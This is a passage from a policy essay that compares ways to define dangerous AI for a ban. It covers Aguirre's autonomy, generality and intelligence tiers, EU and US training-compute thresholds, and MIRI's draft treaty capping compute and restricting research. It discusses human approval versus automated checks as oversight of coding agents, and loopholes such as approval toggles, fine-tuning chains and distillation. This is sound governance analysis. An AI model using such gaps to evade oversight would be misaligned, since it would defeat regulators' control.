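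Morris and colleagues set successive levels at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. Aguirre's tiers refer to a "human expert", a term the essay does not define. For driving, it could mean anyone with a licence, a taxi driver or a racing driver. Even with a definition, somebody would still have to measure both the people and the machine.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of people. Aguirre's tiers are based on the tasks a model does best, but the safe harbour for weak systems is based on the tasks the developer intends the model to do. A company could say it intends its model to run corporations, show that the model is mediocre at this, and claim the safe harbour for a system that writes software better than most engineers. Drafters could fix this by using the model's best tasks for both the tiers and the safe harbour.

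### Scoring the six systems

Applying Aguirre's definitions to the test systems gives the following results, leaving the compute caps aside.

| Test system | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Weak | Weak | Strong | RT-1 |
| Driverless car | Strong | Weak | Depends on which drivers are the yardstick | RT-1 or RT-2 |
| Leading model without tools | Strong if easy additions count | Strong | Strong | RT-3, otherwise RT-2 |
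| Same model as an agent | Strong | Strong | Strong | RT-3 |
| Team of a thousand copies | Strong | Strong | Strong if the law judges the team's combined work | RT-3, possibly RT-2 |
| Power-grid controller | Strong | Weak | Strong | RT-2 |

The caps would probably not stop the team. If each copy used the 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second that Aguirre estimates for a model like GPT-4, the thousand copies would together use 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹. That is enough to require a report but at most a tenth of the cap.

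The grid controller is in the same tier as MuZero, which plays games, although the controller could black out a region. Aguirre's three properties leave out how much a system can affect its surroundings, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade separately as "efficacy". Their examples of the highest grade include controllers of critical infrastructure. Aguirre would move a system up a tier for especially risky uses, and gives the example of a narrow AI with expert knowledge of virology. The engineers' proof might also qualify the grid controller for the safe harbour for guaranteed systems.

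Changing one setting can change the agent's classification. If its user has to approve every step, and the law classifies systems by how they actually run, the agent's autonomy is weak and it belongs in RT-2. If the user then switches approval off, the agent is strong in all three properties and moves to RT-3, and its developer loses the safe harbour for passive systems. The developer would also have needed the authority's approval before training the model, but training finished months ago.

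Companies already change how autonomous a system is without changing its model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in August 2026, new sessions on several plans stopped asking users to approve actions and started using an automated check instead. Users can switch modes by pressing Shift and Tab. Human approval may not have provided much protection, since users had been approving 97% of requests. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% refused it. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. A law that counted a person's click as oversight would have put systems with the less effective safeguard in the lighter regulatory tier.

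Aguirre's wording partly addresses this problem. Strong autonomy includes what a system "can easily be made" to do, and the safe harbour for passive systems applies only if they would stay passive "even under modest modification". On that reading, the agent is in RT-3 whatever its settings. But then the developer gains nothing by requiring approval, and the leading model without tools moves into RT-3 too, because the agent already runs on the same parameters.

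That removes much of what Aguirre promised to protect, since the essay lists "smart and general passive 'oracles'" among the useful systems that would remain. In a note, Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing one property tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous. Aguirre suggests training models with a deliberately limited ability to plan, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. A drafter who wanted to protect such models would still have to define "modest", perhaps by capping the cost or working hours of the modification.

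### Whether three vague words are better than one

An obvious objection is that "high" on three continuous scales replaces one vague term with three. Aguirre partly accepts this and expects many grey areas. He leaves the terms to be defined by standards that groups of companies would develop with NGOs and government agencies, so the regulated companies would help decide what the law covers.

The test is conjunctive, so a system must have all three properties to meet it. If a system clearly lacks one, it stays outside the strictest tier however courts interpret the other two. This works well for the protein predictor, the driverless car and the grid controller. The car, for example, is not general, so it would stay outside that tier even if lawyers disagreed about whether it drives at an expert level. Most AI products do one job, so a conjunctive test would give most developers a clear answer.

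The three-part test gives much less certainty to companies that build general models, the companies a ban is aimed at. Each added condition also gives them another possible way to avoid the ban. A company can add an approval button, advertise a narrow purpose or point to a task its model does poorly. Making the developer prove the exception, as Aguirre does, makes avoidance harder but does not define the terms.

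The three properties also differ in how much they affect classification. Generality alone separates the three narrow test systems from the other three. If a system counts as autonomous whenever someone could easily make it so, removing autonomy from the test would leave the same systems in RT-3. Autonomy would matter only for a general, expert model that could not easily be turned into an agent, and developers would first have to show that they can build such a model.

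## Training-compute thresholds in European and American law

Developers can calculate training compute before building a model, which they can't do for autonomy, generality or intelligence. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and statutes in California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. Developers who cross these thresholds have to test, document or report, but none of the three laws bans their models. Like the drafters of these laws, the drafters of a ban would have to decide which operations to count and who is responsible for a model that several companies have trained in turn.

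### Counting the operations

A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the training program runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. Total training compute is therefore roughly

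C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large language models that use all their parameters on every token. For models that use only some of them each time, P has to mean the active ones.

Suppose a model has 100 billion (10¹¹) parameters and is trained on 15 trillion (1.5 × 10¹³) tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10% below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If the developer uses another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a further stage of training, such as reinforcement learning on coding problems, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

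The guidelines also allow compute to be estimated from the hardware, using the formula C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed it achieves in practice. One of the Commission's examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 5,000 chips would take about six weeks to complete the 9 × 10²⁴ run.

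Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. If a developer reports 9 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, and two honest developers could do identical training runs and report figures on opposite sides of the threshold. That is tolerable when crossing the threshold leads only to paperwork, but a criminal ban would need a narrower margin or a rule on whether doubt counts for or against the developer.

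Deciding which operations count is harder. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data is public. Safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers do not count.

A more important exclusion concerns distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger "parent". The compute used to train the parent does not count towards the small model's total. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the first version of New York's law covered models distilled from frontier models, but the amended definition has no such clause.

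### Two European thresholds

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission decided that a precise list of those tasks was not feasible, a problem shared by any definition that counts domains. Its guidelines instead treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text.

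This lower threshold is only an indication. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP falls outside the definition if it is only good at transcribing speech, playing chess or modelling the weather. A model that proves to be general is covered even if it was trained with less than 10²³ FLOP. Most developers can use the threshold to avoid arguing about whether their model is general, but disputed cases depend on the definition's vague wording.

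Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the higher threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. Its provider (the company that puts it on the market) must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate training compute before the main training run starts, since companies budget for compute in advance.

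The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence and carry out the duties in the meantime. It can't rely on safety measures, because they don't remove the model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The threshold therefore shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle the classification. A ban could use a similar presumption, though criminal courts are wary of making defendants prove their innocence.

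Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's market access, but crossing the compute threshold is not itself grounds for doing so. A 2026 amending regulation postponed the rules on high-risk systems (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025), but the rules for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review.

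The European definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. That exclusion suits a product-safety law, but it would leave a serious gap in a ban meant to stop anyone from creating a dangerous system, because such a ban would have to apply inside the laboratory.

### Pressure to raise the European threshold

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and the Commission can change it without new legislation. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April,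 Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended a threshold of 10²⁶. They thought that 10²⁵ captured too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They reported that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace it grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so a threshold that at first covers only the most advanced models soon covers models far behind the frontier.

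Erben and colleagues also describe reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute. A regulator with limited staff has a reason to raise it, and so does a society that has learned to cope with models of a given strength. The staffing argument is weak for a ban, because a model does not become safer when more companies can build one like it.

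### The American thresholds

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 set the first American threshold. It required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's legislature had by then passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53 requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. The law, in force since January 2026, also protects whistleblowers.

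SB 53 applies to "frontier models". Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists four elements of the definition: a broad training data set, a design "for generality of output", adaptability to a wide range of distinctive tasks, and training compute above 10²⁶ operations. As in Europe, the compute threshold applies only together with a generality requirement. Because the American definition also refers to the model's design, a company could argue that it doesn't cover a very capable model designed only to write software.

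New York's law uses the same four elements. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, even if they have not released anything. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

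Under one section of the New York law, a large developer may train a frontier model of any size if it files a disclosure statement and pays a share of the regulator's costs. Without a current statement, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement only has to give details such as the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts.

California's legislators thought that models below the 10²⁶ threshold could also be dangerous. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

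### Who answers for fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune models that others have trained. The EU, the two states and the authors of SB 1047 each dealt with this differently.

| Law | How it counts fine-tuning | Who becomes responsible |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | A modification counts if it takes more than a third of the original model's training compute | The modifier becomes a provider |
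| California SB 53 | Later fine-tuning and other material modifications count towards 10²⁶ | The frontier developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Same count as California | A developer that used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, creates a new covered model | The fine-tuner above that limit, the original developer below it |

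The Commission deliberately set the European threshold for modifiers high. Its *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will not bring a provider's obligations, and a spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* argued that businesses making small modifications should not be unduly burdened. If a modifier can neither learn nor estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

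Under this rule, a model can pass 10²⁵ without its compute alone requiring anyone to notify the Commission. If the developer of the 9 × 10²⁴ model adds 2 × 10²⁴, the EU counts both stages, because all of a provider's later work belongs to the same model. If a second company adds the same amount to the finished model, it uses only 22% of the original compute and does not become a provider. The guidelines count inherited weights towards a model's total, so the modified model stands at 1.1 × 10²⁵. But the first company's model stopped at 9 × 10²⁴, and the second company has no provider's duties.

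Other companies can then repeat the step. Suppose each uses 30% of the compute of "the original model". For a company further down the chain, the guidelines don't specify whether this means the model it received or the first one in the chain. The table gives the running total under each reading.

| Stage | "Original" means the model received | "Original" means the first model |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
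| After one modifier | 1.17 × 10²⁵ | 1.17 × 10²⁵ |
| After two | 1.52 × 10²⁵ | 1.44 × 10²⁵ |
| After three | 1.98 × 10²⁵ | 1.71 × 10²⁵ |
| After five | 3.34 × 10²⁵ | 2.25 × 10²⁵ |

After n modifiers, the total compute is 1.3ⁿ times the first model's on one reading and 1 + 0.3n times on the other. Both totals grow without limit as modifiers are added, and on the first reading nine modifiers are enough to multiply the compute by more than ten.

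The Commission has some protection against this. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Modifiers who act on the first company's behalf count as part of it, so a company could not avoid the rule by giving the work to contractors. Few companies would use the gap by accident, because the first 30% step alone would take about 1.5 million H100-hours. But independent companies could still modify the model one after another in good faith, and the Commission would have to notice what they had built.

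New York's method of counting compute avoids only part of the problem. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵, the result is a frontier model because both stages count. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use". On the natural reading, neither company has used enough to qualify as a frontier developer.

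SB 1047 would have handled long chains of fine-tuning better. A version fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have remained a derivative of the original model, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause critical harm. Someone would always have been answerable, as long as the first model was itself above 10²⁶ operations. The bill's limit applied to training, not to scaffolding. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained model.

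A ban would work better if it applied to the model's cumulative training compute and forbade anyone from training it past the threshold. Anyone modifying the model would then need to know how much compute had already been used, so developers would have to publish that figure with the weights.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call compute currently the best tool for identifying potentially risky models and triggering further scrutiny. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, explain why. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute predicted text better, and better prediction tends to bring wider abilities. Developers can estimate compute while planning a training run, but they can't test a model until it is finished. Training costs also rise with the number of operations, so a high threshold does not affect students, start-ups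 and most university laboratories.

Large training runs are also hard to hide. A regulator can compare a developer's hardware estimate with the figure from 6 × P × D and investigate if they disagree. Cloud companies record who rented how many chips and for how long, and an outsider can check those records without access to trade secrets. Another warning sign is a model that performs much better than expected from its declared compute. But Erben and colleagues doubt that European regulators can verify everything under present law. The regulators' legal authority to obtain cloud companies' data is unclear, and much of the hardware is in other countries.

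A developer can't easily evade a compute limit by renaming a product or advertising a narrower purpose, as it could under the three-part test. It can stay under the limit by using less compute, but that normally produces a weaker model. The argument for compute limits depends on this relationship, and most of the criticism concerns how long it will hold.

### Smaller models and better methods

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 180-billion-parameter model released in 2023, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, and Llama's developers used about 15 trillion, so 6 × P × D gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and 7.2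 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth as much, for Llama.

Aguirre cites a rate for image recognition at which the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023 would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP at the end of 2026. Hooker suggests adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

Erben and colleagues find that, even at a given point in time, training compute tracks average performance over many tasks but is unreliable for predicting performance on any one task, where the choice of training technique may matter more. Total compute is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen.

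Heim and Koessler accept that compute is imperfect, but they think it is misguided to ask whether capability thresholds are better, because the two work together. This is a good answer for the laws they have in mind, which use compute as a first filter. If the threshold wrongly includes a harmless model, the regulator's closer review will correct the mistake. A dangerous model that the threshold misses gets no such review unless the law provides another way to reach it, such as the Commission's power to designate models. A ban that consisted only of a compute threshold would have no way to correct either mistake.

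### Compute spent while the model runs

All three laws count operations during training. A finished model also uses about two operations per active parameter for every token it reads or writes, and extra computation at this stage can now improve its answers. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps, or try a problem many times and choose the best answer. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a contest of abstract puzzles, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in one setting and 87.5% in another that used 172 times as much computation. A law would count the same training compute in both settings.

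The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), argues that a rapid shift towards inference scaling could derail governance based on training thresholds. He separates computation that serves users after release from computation that runs a model as part of training its successor. The Commission's guidelines partly cover the second kind, since they count the compute used to generate private training data, including discarded attempts. They don't count operations after release unless those operations go into further training.

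The amount of uncounted computation can be large. At the upper estimate of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, the thousand-copy team would take about ten days to perform 9 × 10²⁴ operations, as many as the example model's entire training. At the lower estimate of 10¹⁸, it would take 104 days.

Training still limits what extra run-time compute can achieve, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may fail no matter how many attempts it makes. Erben and colleagues note that developers still spent most of their training compute on the first, general stage. But the share going to later stages was growing. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the budget for its R1 model on later training to improve its reasoning.

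A legislature could add a limit on operations per second, as Aguirre does. That would regulate how customers use a model as well as how a developer builds it. A developer knows how much compute it plans to use for training but cannot predict how many copies its customers will run, or for how long.

### The six systems under the thresholds

The developer of the leading model has not published how much compute was used to train it, so the results below are based on an assumed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The thousand copies run on a model trained with a hundredth of that compute, or 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

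| Test system | EU: general-purpose model | EU: presumed systemic risk | California and New York: frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | No | No | No |
| Driverless car | No | No | No |
| Leading model without tools | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same model as an agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Team of a thousand copies | Yes | No | No |
| Power-grid controller | No | No | No |

The wording of each law excludes the three narrow systems, however much compute they used, because they are not general. Under the revoked executive order, by contrast, a protein predictor trained mainly on amino-acid sequences would have triggered a report at 10²³ operations, since that threshold did not depend on generality. A ban that copied only the compute threshold would cover any narrow model trained with enough compute.

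The training-compute thresholds in European and American law do not distinguish a model that answers questions from one that uses tools and works alone for days, because writing the scaffolding takes no training compute. This makes the thresholds harder to evade than a test of autonomy, since switching off an approval button does not change a model's training compute. But a ban with the same threshold would prohibit the question-answering model along with the agent.

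The team of a thousand copies stays below both higher thresholds because these laws count a model's training once, however many copies run. The EU result would change if the leading model were assumed to have taken more than 10²⁷ FLOP, because the smaller one would then be above 10²⁵ and presumed to pose systemic risk. The leading model would have to exceed 10²⁸ for the smaller one to reach the American threshold. The company could also have distilled the smaller model from the leading one, which would give the team much of the leading model's ability without the compute that produced it.

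## A draft treaty that caps training compute and restricts research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) presents a model treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The treaty would ban training above a compute threshold much lower than those that trigger testing and reporting duties in the European and American laws. It would also restrict research, because better training methods would otherwise let developers build ever stronger models under the same limit. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers catastrophe the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. The United States and China would lead the treaty, other countries would join, and the restrictions could last for decades.

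### Limits on training

Article I forbids states to develop artificial superintelligence, which the treaty defines as AI so far beyond human cognitive performance that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Alone, this ban would be as hard to enforce as any other ban worded by outcome. The treaty therefore presumes that a developer who breaks the compute limits without authorization was trying to build superintelligence, so in practice enforcement depends on those numerical limits.

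| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with code and data, written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

An existing model is one created before the treaty takes effect. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues think states can't stop people from running these models but can stop them from making major changes to them. Companies could also keep running their existing models. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a declared facility, where inspectors would check that nobody uses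 them for prohibited training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

The limits apply to each training run, and the definitions don't say when several runs count as one. A developer could do a hundred runs just below 10²² FLOP, for a total of almost 10²⁴, without having to report any of them. Sixteen H100s could complete each run in about a week, and all hundred in about two years. Counting a model's cumulative compute would close this gap.

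Unlike the European and American definitions, the treaty has no test of generality, so its limits apply to narrow and general models alike. A technical body may grant exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general considers safe, and an exception can allow supervised training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty does not define "safe", so a company building a weather model would have to ask whether its model qualified.

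The technical body can also propose new thresholds, but any member of an executive council can veto them. At first, the council's only members are the United States and China. In an emergency, the director-general may change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as protection against pressure to relax the limits, but it makes tightening them just as hard. If either government refuses a lower cap, the old cap stays in force while the models it permits become stronger.

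### Reasons for a low cap

The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the American one. A training run of that size cost around a million dollars in 2025. In a separate post, MIRI explains that it would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities before it is trained, and nobody knows how much compute would produce superintelligence. Researchers can extrapolate how well a larger model will predict text if algorithms and data stay fixed, but they can't reliably infer from this how well it will do things like AI research. MIRI recommends braking, as a driver would in fog with a cliff an unknown distance ahead.

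The team had two further reasons for setting the cap below the compute used to train the leading models of 2025, which it did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. AI companies had begun to say that they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. The team also expected the treaty to take effect one or two years later, when the same 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a more capable model. It calls the cap a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP will be too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms available when the treaty starts.

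The fog argument supports a low cap but not this specific one, since it would justify 10²³ equally well. Practical limits favor a higher cap. MIRI notes that inspectors would notice a training run on 100,000 chips much more easily than one on 1,000, but says it gave this consideration little weight.

### How better methods weaken a fixed cap

Developers keep finding algorithms and data that let them reach a given ability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a cap of F operations will allow, after t years, a model that would take

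F × rᵗ

operations today. Scher and colleagues assume that r is 3. After three years, a cap of 10²⁴ would then allow what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ now.

Their rate rounds a 2024 estimate for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in models up to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, still lists that estimate, a halving every 8.4 months, which is a factor of 2.7 a year. The estimate leaves out the later stages, which companies now use to teach models to reason. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the rate for all stages together at a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance of being between 2 and 50.

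Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the treaty, has since raised his estimate of algorithmic progress. In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025), he uses an index of ten benchmarks to measure how fast the least compute needed to reach each score fell between 2023 and 2025. It fell by a factor of about 60 a year by a weighted average, and 16 by the median. Taking other research into account, he expects a factor of about 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

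| Assumed yearly fall | Source of the rate | What a cap of 10²⁴ allows after three years, in today's FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times | Pretraining only | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | The treaty's commentary | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 10²⁷ |
| 20 times | Scher | 8 × 10²⁷ |

By Epoch AI's figure, within three years the cap would allow the equivalent of twice the compute assumed here for the leading test model. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show the process on a small scale. The treaty would have prohibited training Qwen2.5-72B. Seven and a half months after releasing that model, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which outperformed it with a tenth of the training compute, roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The treaty would have allowed training the newer model with the inspectors' approval. The newer model writes much more text before it answers, so some of the computation has moved from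 training to use.

These rates are uncertain. Scher's estimates for individual score levels range from 2× to 30,000× a year, and developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks. One commenter argued that the result depended on two inefficient early models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16× and a weighted average of 44×. The commenter withdrew the objection and agreed that 3× is too low.

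The high estimates measure how fast other developers catch up after someone has reached an ability with more compute. They are suited to judging whether a cap would keep today's abilities scarce, but they probably overstate how fast the cap would stop preventing superintelligence, because under a worldwide ban nobody could reach it first with a larger run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason to expect slower progress under a cap. Some improvements save proportionately more compute in large runs than in small ones, and two of these could account for most of the gains from 2017 to 2023. If training runs stopped growing, the savings from such improvements would stop growing too. But the experiments behind this finding used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the cap.

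The rate remains uncertain in the most recent data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the prediction error of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that this happened because OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the fall came from more compute, which a cap would stop.

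### Distillation

Distillation is one of the quickest ways to catch up. A small model is trained to reproduce the answers of a larger "teacher" model, or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. If that ratio held for today's much larger models, a developer could stay under 10²⁴ FLOP while copying a teacher trained with up to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

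The treaty allows existing models to keep running, so many would remain available as teachers for distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. Its definition of a training run covers only computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so the compute a teacher uses to generate examples would not count. The EU, by contrast, counts compute spent on generating private training data. The treaty's technical body could leave distillation off its list of approved techniques, but the list applies only to training above 10²² FLOP, and nobody checks training below that threshold.

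A regulator could try to keep pace by lowering the cap. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, a cap that starts at 10²⁴ operations has to drop to 10²² after two years, and 16 H100s can perform that many in a week. If it falls threefold a year, the cap reaches 10²² in a little over four years. Soon afterwards, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring would work and consider it morally undesirable even if it did, so they propose to stop the research that makes it necessary.

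### What counts as restricted research

Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency and about new kinds of AI. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. A method unrelated to current ones might need so little compute that the cap would be irrelevant.

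Article VIII says that it restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification". It gives four examples:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase" its capabilities towards superintelligence, or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to build it;
- decentralized training methods that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute limits;
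- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the technical body sorts restricted research into controlled work, which it monitors, and banned work, which nobody may fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist. The division also answers researchers' questions about where the boundary lies and can propose moving it.

The wording sets no number for "significantly" or "dramatically". Suppose ten research groups each find a way to save 10% of the compute. No single saving is dramatic, but together they cut the requirement to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the original, nearly the threefold fall that the treaty's commentary expects in a year. Permitting all ten would let ordinary progress continue, while banning them all would enforce a stricter rule than the one in the text. The problem grows over the treaty's long time horizon. If savings were only 10%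 a year for 30 years, a cap of 10²⁴ would end up allowing training that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ today.

Applied research is exempt if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". The exemption works for a hospital that trains a known kind of model to find tumours in scans. It works less well for someone who invents a better training method in the process, because the same method may improve a general model. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, tested it mainly on translation, so officials reading a proposal for that research would have seen a specific application.

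The treaty could also restrict other ordinary work. Hospitals that want to train a model together without pooling their patients' records need a decentralized training method, and whether that is legal depends on whether somebody could use the method to build superintelligence. The treaty's definition of AI chips includes graphics processors, so an engineer designing a more efficient graphics card for games could be doing restricted research. The opening words of Article VIII might exclude the card, since it hardly advances anyone towards superintelligence, but the article's list of examples includes chip design without requiring that it advance superintelligence.

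The article may also miss work that its drafters want to stop. They write in their commentary that the ban has to cover algorithms for running models, but the first example in the article covers only methods for training them. Better scaffolding for a team of a thousand copies of a model is therefore not on the list, and to restrict it, an official would have to argue that it materially advances superintelligence.

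The list of approved techniques is much more precise. A technique is either on it or not, and an inspector who finds an unlisted algorithm in a large training run has evidence that someone did forbidden research. Research that never reaches such a run would be harder to detect. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for states to track. But they also estimate that millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and they admit that a few people with common hardware could work on a different approach unnoticed.

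A treaty binds governments, so each would have to write the research ban into national law, with penalties. American courts might strike down wording this vague, and a ban on publishing would also raise free speech questions. Since 1946, the United States has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional, and the government dropped the case that might have decided it in 1979.

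### Two related drafts

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, had proposed the same cap two years earlier in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which would ban systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and have states regulate those above 10²¹. MIRI's text is close to another draft treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

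| | Miotti | Draft accompanying the book | MIRI treaty |
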